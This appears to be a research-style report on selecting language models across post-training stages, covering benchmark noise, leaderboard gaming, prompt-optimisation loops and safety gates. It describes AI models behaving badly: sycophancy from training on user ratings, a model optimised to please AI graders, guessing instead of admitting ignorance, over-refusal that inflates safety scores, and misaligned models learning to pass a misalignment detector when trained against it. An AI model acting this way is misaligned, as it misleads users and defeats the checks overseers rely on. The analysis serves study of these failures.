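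OpenAI usually tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines those that look good into one model and evaluates the result. The April changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, included better use of user feedback, of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and of newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

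Each change may have added a little to B in the same direction. Testing each one separately would show a small gain and no obvious problem, but the combined model would have the sum of all the increases. Testing changes one at a time also can't detect an effect that appears only when two of them are combined.

The review had three main sources of evidence about the combined model's behaviour. Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions with those of other users, suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update rather than hold it back because of these impressions alone.

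The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If users give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, training on ratings makes the model more flattering, which then raises its ratings in the test. Testing with more users would have increased confidence in the wrong result. There were fewer expert testers and their evidence was harder to quantify, but they judged the model by a different standard. However, they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

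OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results look good. These changes would make release decisions depend partly on judgment. Until then, the evaluations that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users.

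### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the paper in which Singh and colleagues described Meta's 27 private variants, involves both sampling noise and proxy error. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons that aren't ties.

To estimate the benefit of private testing, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1200 and recorded the highest rating as the number of variants grew. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. They also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from their own company, Cohere, to the real leaderboard. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya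 model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the simulated gain depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. A technical note from the same side, *Feedback on Figure 7*, added that the simulation mixed the luck of the votes, which shrinks as votes accumulate, with real differences between variants. The operators consider helping providers find the best variant part of a benchmark's job. In their own simulation, 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes gave an advantage of about 11 points, which would fade as new votes arrived after release.

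The operators also pointed out that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, and they are right that the gap was ordinary noise. Intervals of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points. However, a provider who publishes the higher rating benefits from that noise. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 equal variants would be overstated by about 21 points on average. The operators' figure is roughly half that because it assumes more votes.

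In an earlier reply, LMArena's operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a provider releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought this missed the main point, which is that providers can test dozens of models and quietly drop the rest. LMArena later changed how it shows such scores. Under its September 2025 policy, any provider can test several variants, and LMArena marks a rating from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

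Fresh votes remove the luck but not the proxy error, because new voters with the same tastes will reward the same features. Llama 4 Maverick, the model Meta entered, reached second place in April 2025, but users who tried it didn't find it that good. A press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, gives a possible reason. The leaderboard version differed slightly from the public one and was "optimized for conversationality". The votes may have measured quite accurately how much voters liked the model's conversation, rather than how useful the public version was.

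Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on leaderboard data by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, each with a different share of its training data taken from Chatbot Arena conversations. They measured how often a judge model preferred each version's answers to those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the leaderboard, and tested each version's general knowledge on MMLU.

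| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

A developer ranking these three candidates by ArenaHard would see a lead of 26 points, with no gain in general knowledge. That fits the causal form of Goodhart's law, although the models may also have become better at the kinds of questions Arena users ask. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model, so the result doesn't show that the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

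A developer can specialise in this way without seeing leaked questions. *Strategic Evaluation* (2026) models a developer who knows which kinds of task a benchmark covers and trains to score well on them. Truong, Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot guarantee the best model for society if it leaves out some of the tasks that matter. Drawing the tasks at random from a private set gives the developer a reason to train more broadly, because any kind of task might come up. The benefit fades over repeated rounds as the developer learns which kinds of task tend to appear, unless the evaluators keep adding new ones.

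### Equal index scores, unequal work

Two models with similar combined benchmark scores can perform quite differently on real work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how they and four other models did on tasks taken from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index. The models' work was graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard on any task.

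The index gave no reason to prefer either of the two. Epoch's tasks are also a proxy. They reflect one organisation's work and its staff's judgment, so the 17 points may not carry over to other users. Mowshowitz suggests a possible cause in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, but it describes a model with a high B.

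The two models rank in the opposite order on other tests of professional work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional tasks. It also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found it bad at software engineering.

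The previous generation showed a similar pattern within the index itself. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. When Epoch calculated the index from software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A team choosing a model to write code would therefore have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

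## Choosing the model that the next stage starts from

In the invented pipeline, each stage starts from the previous stage's winner, but the model that scores highest at one stage may not be the best after more training. The developer also ranks every stage's candidates on the same 500 questions, so luck from one choice can carry over into the next.

### High scores before reinforcement learning

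Many teams get the SFT model's scores as high as they can before starting RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether this works. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on worked maths solutions, varying the number and kind of examples and the number of passes through them. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on maths problems and compared their scores on seven maths benchmarks before and after.

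The SFT scores and final scores agreed only partly. In one group of Llama models, the SFT score explained 43% of the variation in the final score. Across four comparisons, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 to 0.78, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The model with the top SFT score was therefore a much better choice than one picked at random, but often not the best one.

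Repeating the same examples or training on the shortest solutions could give a misleading score. The Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its score after RL stopped improving beyond two passes. Models trained on the shortest solutions learned them quickly and scored well at first, but gained much less from RL than models trained on a mixture of lengths.

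The likely reason is that with GRPO, the RL method they used, a model learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, because no answer scores above the group's average. A useful starting model needs to find a right answer at least occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

Suppose model A always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest. Model B always solves 60% and solves each of the others one time in 20. With one answer per question, A scores 70% and B scores 62%, so A ranks higher. With 64 answers per question, A still solves 70%, but B solves about 98% at least once. RL can reinforce B's occasional successes, but A produces no correct answers to reinforce on the questions it fails.

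When Kang and colleagues ranked the SFT models by pass@64 instead of ordinary accuracy, the correlation with the final ranking rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. They also tried ranking by prediction error on worked solutions the models hadn't trained on, which rises when a model has memorised its training data. This gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.94, but it is only fair for comparing models trained on the same kind of data.

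To estimate pass@k for a question, the developer collects n answers, counts the correct ones, c, and calculates

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one of eight answers is correct, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 50%. The formula needs n to be at least k, so pass@64 takes at least 64 answers per question. For eight candidates and 500 questions, that is 256,000 answers instead of 4,000.

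These results cover only maths and one family of RL algorithms. Kang and colleagues also took each model's best result over several RL runs and checkpoints as its final score, so luck inflates those scores too. But other work supports the same conclusion. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started RL from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 passes of supervised training. RL eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints, although the 16-pass checkpoint had a higher single-answer score than the 8-pass one. In *PriFT* (2026), one supervised method produced a stronger model than standard SFT, but that model then gained less from RL.

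Some of a model's own scores can still be a good guide. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints from early in pretraining and found that a checkpoint's pass@k score predicted how well RL would work.

The same problem can arise before fine-tuning starts. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it was up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. They argue that longer pretraining makes a model's weights more sensitive to change, so the same fine-tuning destroys more of what the model has learned. They didn't see the reversal in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

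### Two starting points for Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 team ran a direct comparison with its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. It gave 1,000 steps of RL to the SFT model and, separately, to the DPO model trained from it. The table shows how far the DPO model was ahead before and after RL, in points:

| Test | Lead before RL | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 7.3 | 2.7 |
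| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 2.8 | 7.5 |

Here the higher scorer, the DPO model, was also the better starting point, and the team continued from it. It kept most of its average lead after RL, but the gaps on individual tests changed a lot. The two models finished about level on tests that RL targeted directly, such as the maths set Omega. The DPO model stayed ahead on AlpacaEval, which RL didn't improve.

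The team trained only one model from each starting point for this comparison, so the smaller differences could easily reverse in another run. Even the change on GPQA may be partly luck, since that was the noisiest test in the team's measurements. The two starting models also differed by a whole stage of training, so the gap between them may be larger and more lasting than a gap between two models trained with the same recipe and different seeds.

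The DPO model's answers were less varied than the SFT model's, but its pass@k on AIME problems was higher for every k up to 32. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal to screen models for low variety before RL, on the grounds that overtrained models with less varied answers do worse. This screen might have counted against the DPO model. Variety helps only if some of the varied answers are right, and pass@k directly measures how often at least one of k answers is correct.

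### Ranking models after further fine-tuning

A developer can also compare candidates by how well they perform after extra training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data, using the same three learning rates and five passes. They kept the version that scored best on a separate validation set, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then ranked the models on each benchmark's test questions.

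Without the extra training, the benchmarks often differed on which models were best. Kendall's τ between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, which means they put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. After fine-tuning, the average τ rose to 0.76, or the same order for about 88% of pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. The researchers think the original scores partly reflect how much each model had already trained for a particular test, and that giving every model the same training removes this advantage. If they are right, a candidate that leads because its training data resembled the ranking evaluation could lose its lead once all the candidates have trained on similar data.

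They also found a way to predict, with little compute, the later rankings of models that had only been pretrained. How well such a model predicted new text from Wikipedia and other sources agreed closely with its rank after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The figure was 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, so this method is less useful for choosing among SFT or DPO candidates.

The study is weaker evidence for a pool like the eight SFT candidates. Its models came from six families and ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so they differed far more than models trained with one recipe. The study also used supervised fine-tuning on the tested task, rather than RL, for the extra training.

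But a developer can borrow the idea by running a short version of the next stage on each tied candidate and ranking the results. In the invented pipeline, that would mean four short DPO runs, one for each SFT model tied for first place. Short trials are less dependable for RL because, as Kang and colleagues note, the model that improves fastest at first may not finish best.

### Several survivors, an average or a fresh start

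Instead of running short trials, the developer can carry more than one model forward. For example, they could train four DPO candidates from each of the top two SFT models, rather than eight from the top one. The training compute is the same, but half of the runs start from a model that is probably slightly worse.

Suppose the true spread at each stage is 1 point and each candidate's own noise is 0.95 points, as when all candidates answer the same questions. Suppose the SFT models also differ in potential, meaning how much DPO will add to them, and that their current scores contain no information about this. The table shows the expected true gain from both choices together, in points, compared with picking at random each time:

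| Spread in potential | Continue from the winner | Continue from the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Carrying two models forward is worthwhile once the spread in potential exceeds about 0.7 points. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that potential can vary that much when candidates differ in their data or number of passes. For candidates that differ only in seed, the visible scores may be the best guide available.

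Averaging the weights of several candidates avoids choosing between them. The Olmo 3 team did this before fine-tuning as well, merging two runs of a late pretraining stage that differed only in seed. The runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths, and the merged 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.7. A similar merge in early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model brought no comparable gain.

The next stage extended the length of text the model could handle, and the merged model's maths score fell to 61.4, below the scores of both original runs. The team didn't put the two unmerged models through that stage, so nobody knows how much of the merged model's advantage survived. An averaged model's higher score doesn't show that it is a better one to train further.

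A third option is to restart from an earlier model and carry over only the data. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over ten rounds. In each round, a judge model chose the best of 200 responses to each of 50,000 new prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model again on the chosen responses from all the rounds so far. They restarted because the latest model might have overfitted or forgotten things that the base model knew. Scores improved through all ten rounds, but the researchers didn't test continuing from the latest model. Wolf and colleagues made that comparison for RLHF, and restarting from the supervised model worked better.

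Yasunaga and colleagues also drew the 200 responses from the latest model and two early SFT models trained with different seeds. At the third round, this mix scored 7.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, compared with 7.53 for the latest model alone. The difference is tiny, but they noticed that the latest model alone made up more answers on some topics, such as science. The early models had trained directly on reliable answers and did better on those topics.

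Restarting takes more compute with each round because the dataset keeps growing. It also works only if the useful part of a stage can be captured in a dataset, which is easier for a set of good answers than for the results of a long run of RL.

### Adding up the leads from three stages

Suppose the developer adds up the winners' leads to report how much the choices contributed to the finished assistant. In the simplest version of the pipeline, each candidate is tested on its own 500 questions and the true spread is 1 point. By the formula for a single choice, the winner's expected lead over the average is about 3.2 points at each stage, so the three leads add up to about 9.7. Of that total, about 1.9 points (about 0.6 per stage) are a real gain from choosing, and about 7.8 are luck.

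With new questions at each stage, the finished assistant's score is too high by only about 2.6 points, the luck in the last choice. The leads from the three stages add up to 7.8 points, but that sum includes the luck of the first two winners, which doesn't affect the final score.

Even the total of 1.9 points is right only if each true lead survives the later stages in full. If each later stage halved the lead, a quarter of the SFT lead and half of the DPO lead would remain at the end, and the total true gain would be about 1.1 points.

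In the actual pipeline, every candidate answers the same 500 questions. The expected lead at each stage is then about 2.0 points, of which 1.0 is real. The three leads add up to 5.9 points, but the true gain is 3.1. Reusing the questions from stage to stage also creates a new problem, because the SFT winner happened to do well on these questions and the DPO candidates trained from it will probably answer many of them the same way.

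The finished assistant's score is about 0.9 points too high if none of the luck passes from one model to the next, 1.6 if half does, and 2.8 if all of it does. The noise that all the candidates share is additional, and it stays the same at every stage.

If little of the luck passes on, a different mistake becomes likely. Suppose the developer compares the DPO candidates with the SFT winner to check that DPO helped. The winner's score on these questions is about 0.9 points too high, so a DPO candidate that is truly 0.9 points better will look no better, and the developer might drop a useful stage.

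### Twenty rounds on the same questions

Hu and Tang also studied repeated selection using the same questions. In each round of their experiments, a language model with fixed weights receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four questions that it got wrong, and writes up to four new versions of the instruction. A program scores the new versions on a small selection set. If the best one scores higher than the current instruction, it becomes the starting point for the next round. All 20 rounds use the same selection set.

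Hu and Tang used the GSM8K maths problems and two sorting tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types, and in Banking77 it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. For each task, they measured the instructions' real quality on 600 held-out questions.

For the main study, they wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and used eight random seeds in each setting. The models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much accuracy on the 600 held-out questions improved, and how far the final score on the selection set exceeded it, both in points:

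| Setting | Real gain, 16 questions | Overstatement, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Overstatement, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no method gained more than about 3 points.

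Most of the rewrites made the instruction worse. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every new version on the held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, depending on the setting, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. When nearly all the options are worse than the current one, a version that appears better often does so by chance.

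Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, had the same problem when it started from a good instruction. With 16 questions, its reported gains over the first four seeds were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but its real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. GEPA, a published tool that improves prompts, also had this problem. With 16 validation questions, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, while its real gain was 19.2.

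Reusing the selection set can also make a loop reject real improvements, an effect that Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction has a real accuracy of 60% but won partly by luck, scoring 70% on the selection set. A new version with a real accuracy of 65% will lose to it unless it also gets lucky on those questions. The inflated score can keep out harmful rewrites as well as good ones.

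The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. In the first round, 61% of rewrites appeared better on the reused selection set, and 50% were better on the held-out questions. In rounds 11 to 20, only 1.7% appeared better on the selection set, but 16% were better on the held-out questions. Most of those late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, roughly the precision of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round, the final gain was no larger.

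### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If loops accept too many changes that score higher only by chance, a stricter rule should help. Hu and Tang compared the ordinary greedy rule, which accepts the best version whenever its score is higher, with three alternatives.

One was a statistical test at the 5% level, based on the questions that only one of the two versions answered correctly. With 16 questions, this test is very strict. A new version that wins four such questions and loses none fails, because two equally good versions would produce that result about 6% of the time. Across 32 runs, the test accepted only three changes in total. On TREC, the final instructions were 7.4 and 12.3 points worse than those from greedy choice.

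Another rule used half of the selection set to choose a version and the other half to confirm that it was better. It ended 1.6 points below greedy choice on average, with a standard error of 1.2. The third rule estimated how much of each gain was likely to be real, using a separate trial run to estimate how often rewrites help. It ended 2.1 points below greedy choice, with a standard error of 1.1. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither rule showed any sign of an advantage over greedy choice in complete runs with 16 questions.

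The stricter rules made better individual decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes. But this caution has a drawback over a whole run, because a loop can't build on a large early improvement it rejected, whereas it may later recover from accepting a slightly harmful change.

### From instructions to model weights

The same calculations about luck apply to fine-tuned models, but luck has far fewer opportunities to affect selection in the invented pipeline. That pipeline makes three choices among eight candidates using 500 questions, compared with 20 choices among up to four candidates using as few as 16 questions. Hu and Tang's results with 256 questions are the closer comparison.

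Their finding that most changes do harm applies less directly to training stages. A rewrite is a guess by a small model, while a training stage uses a large amount of new data, and developers usually include it because it has helped before. The average score of Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model rose from 70.1 after SFT to 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after RL.

A stage can still make a model worse. When the Olmo 3 team continued SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model, the average score of a development version fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO with the same answers, paired with much worse ones, raised it to 72.9. A developer who always continues with the best of eight new candidates will end up with a worse model if all eight are worse than the one they came from. Including the starting model in the comparison prevents this but makes lock-in possible.

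It is also unclear how much of a model's luck on an evaluation carries over to models trained from it. A new instruction can change a model's answers to many questions at once, and Hu and Tang found that rewrites of an instruction resembled one another more than they resembled the original. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate may preserve more of the starting model's answers, including the lucky ones, than a long RL run.

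The best direct figures for trained weights come from choosing among checkpoints. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which compares ways of branching a model's answers during RL, found that picking the best-scoring checkpoints raised results by an average of 1.7 to 2.0 points compared with using a checkpoint from a fixed point in training. Part of that gain may be real, since some checkpoints are better than others. The older methods in the comparison gained slightly more than the new ones, so the choice of checkpoint can also affect which method appears better.

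### Why reuse has often done less harm than expected

Reusing test questions is most misleading when each new attempt depends on earlier scores. If a contestant who knows none of the answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions submits 100 sets of random guesses, the best set will score about 56%. The contestant can then use the scores to build a better set by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below half and taking the majority answer to each question across all 100 sets. The result scores about 64% on this test but still only 50% on new questions.

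Two 2015 papers propose ways to limit this. Dwork and colleagues' *The Reusable Holdout* describes how to answer many questions about a held-out dataset while revealing little about it. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, so contestants can't build on small lucky gains. Both papers are about adaptive data analysis, the study of what happens when the results of one analysis influence the next.

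Real competitions have been less vulnerable to overfitting than the theory allows. On the competition site Kaggle, contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the final ranking uses another part. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores across many competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting, despite large numbers of submissions. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their order stayed much the same. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images, not to reuse. Zhang and colleagues also note that rankings transferred well between older machine learning benchmarks.

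The size of the evaluation set explains some of the difference from Hu and Tang's loops. The ImageNet set that researchers usually report on has 50,000 images. A model that gets 75% of them right has a standard error of about 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points on 500 questions and about 11 on 16. The ImageNet models also differed by much more than a point or two, so chance couldn't change their order much.

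Most of the contestants' new models were also real attempts to do the task better, not attempts to exploit the scores as the random guesser does. They tended to make mistakes on the same images, so the random part of their differences in score was small. The invented pipeline has the same advantage.

In other ways, developers of language models are more exposed, because they often rewrite the training data after reading wrong answers, and test questions can leak into it. Each stage also starts from the weights of the model selected in the previous one, so the new model may inherit some answers that the earlier model got right by luck.

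The ImageNet result is also more about how the models rank than how high they score. The developer in the invented pipeline could make three sensible choices using the same 500 questions and still report a final score that is 1 to 3 points too high.

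## Choosing models by safety and alignment tests

The 500 questions in the invented pipeline cover maths, coding and following instructions. The developer also wants honest answers, but none of the questions tests honesty. Ranking the candidates by these scores therefore doesn't select for honesty, and can even favour a dishonest candidate.

### What a capability ranking leaves out

The eight SFT candidates come from one alignment strategy, but some may still be better aligned than others. If alignment is uncorrelated with the capability score, the candidate with the highest score will on average be no better aligned than one picked at random. If the correlation is −0.3, it will on average be 0.3 × 1.42, or 0.43, standard deviations worse aligned than the pool average.

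The way a test is marked can by itself produce a negative correlation between score and honesty. Suppose two candidates each know the answers to 340 of the 500 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the remaining 160. The other guesses and is right one time in ten, so it gets 356 right and ranks higher, although the developer wanted honest answers.

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, chosen because they push the model's weights in much the same direction as harmful ones. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose to over 70%, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples from the same data. A maths test might show no difference between the two models.

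Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on maths, science and reading tasks and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Accuracy was generally highest after the fifth pass, so a developer would probably pick that version. Harmful answers usually became more common during the first two passes and less common later. For the two larger models, the last version was about as safe as the original, so choosing by accuracy barely reduced safety. For the smallest model, harmfulness rose on average.

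The same experiments show how a safety score can mislead. Some models that had trained on multiple-choice questions also answered the safety questions with a single letter. The judge model marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. For models fine-tuned on general instructions, one judge rated harmfulness and another rated whether the model had complied with the request, and their results conflicted. Which candidate looks safest may therefore depend on the judge.

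### A gate, a share of the score, or the ranking itself

Suppose the developer adds a safety test of 500 questions, and four of the candidates get these results:

| Candidate | Capability questions passed | Safety questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 362 | 465 |
| B | 359 | 478 |
| C | 352 | 489 |
| D | 337 | 496 |

The developer could require a minimum safety score and rank the rest by capability, combine both scores in a weighted average, or require a minimum capability score and rank the rest by safety. Any of the four candidates can win, depending on the rule:

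| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Capability only | A |
| Weighted average, safety weight below 19% | A |
| Weighted average, safety weight 19% to 39% | B |
| Weighted average, safety weight 39% to 68% | C |
| Weighted average, safety weight above 68% | D |
| Safety gate at 475, then highest capability | B |
| Capability gate at 350, then highest safety | C |

In a weighted average, more correct maths answers can make up for unsafe answers, to an extent set by the weights the developer has to choose. Safety was one of twelve tests in the Tülu 3 average and had a weight of about 8%.

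A safety gate rules out that exchange, but it also gives candidate C no credit over B for its 11 extra safe answers. A gate suits a requirement that a model either meets or doesn't. Ranking by safety under a capability gate suits a developer who already has a capable model and wants to make it safer. But this ranking favours anything that raises the safety score, including refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would pass all 500 safety questions, so the developer also needs a gate against excessive refusal.

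Any of these rules depends on having the right test. The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's review partly because no release test measured sycophancy.

### How ReSI ranks by safety

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) repeatedly retrains a model to resist misuse, ranking candidates by safety subject to two pass/fail checks. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model with disguised harmful requests, and the system collects the attacks that work. It then runs small training trials, each of which pairs one source of attacks with one alignment method and uses 512 successful attacks. It shortlists up to two pairings with the largest safety gains and runs full training with each.

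A candidate from this last step is eligible if it meets three conditions:

- Its attack success rate is lower than the current model's.
- It answers harmless requests that look harmful at a rate no more than 3 percentage points below the original model's.
- It follows instructions with an accuracy no more than 3 points below the original model's.

The eligible candidate with the largest safety gain becomes the current model for the next round. If none is eligible, the loop stops. Comparing candidates with the original model matters because a new 3-point loss in each round could add up to 9 points over three rounds. *Safin-1.5* (2026), a later report on a safety-focused model, uses the same rule.

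The validation sets are small, usually 128 requests for safety and 50 prompts for each of the two other conditions. In one recorded round, the original model followed the instructions in 98% of the 50 prompts, so a candidate needed at least 48 correct to pass. If the 50 prompts were a fresh random sample, a candidate with a true rate of 90% would pass about one time in nine, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about one time in three.

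The safety condition is even looser, since preventing one more attack out of 128 is enough to meet it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) calls such rules greedy gates and warns that they can let harmful updates through, as happened in Hu and Tang's loops.

In that recorded round, the model was Qwen3.6-27B. The best small trial cut its attack success rate to 16% on H-CoT, a set of 50 attacks that target a model's reasoning. The full-size version scored 26% and followed instructions on only 92% of prompts, so it was not eligible. The system still continued training from it with reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, the attack success rate was 4% and instruction following was back to 96%. After 50 steps, the attack success rate had risen to 8%, so the system kept the version from step 20. The difference between 4% and 8% is two attacks out of 50, which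 could easily be luck.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the finished models with X-Teaming, an attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation and played no part in training or selection:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in GPQA score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.5% | 17.0% | +3.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100.0% | 27.7% | −5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.7% | 37.7% | +1.0 |
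| Safin-1 | 64.8% | 43.4% | +1.5 |

The safety gains are far larger than noise on 159 test behaviours could explain. Ministral's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell by 5 points. No gate covered science questions, so the rule could not prevent this. The share of harmless requests that Ministral and Safin-1 answered also fell by 2.8 points from the start, just inside the tolerance.

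Some of the other final results are weaker evidence because, as Zheng and colleagues note, the final tests of H-CoT attacks, harmless requests and instruction following overlap with the questions that guided selection. They also ran each comparison only once.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

A developer with a test for misalignment can use it to reject models or train models to pass it. In his March 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses are very different. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post on whether developers should train models to satisfy such tests, lists MacDermott's post.

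MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, where a random idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average for each pass.

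Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Training will probably find that change. Nearly every model will then pass, and still only about 10% of passing models will be aligned. MacDermott considers the 10% figure likely but not certain, because it depends on how training changes the weights, whereas the 50% figure for rejection follows directly from the assumptions.

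Rejecting models by their test scores leaves each model as it was, whereas training on a score changes the model and exploits the score much harder. Choosing is like asking strangers to translate a sentence into French on the spot, when most of those who can do it speak French, while training is like advertising a large prize for the translation, which gives people time to look the answer up.

### Where the calculation breaks down

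The 50% figure depends on how common aligned models are and how much more often they pass. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model is aligned about 2% of the time. MacDermott accepts this. Several tests with independent errors would help. In the original example, a model that passes two such tests has a 90% chance of being aligned, though it takes about 11 runs to find one.

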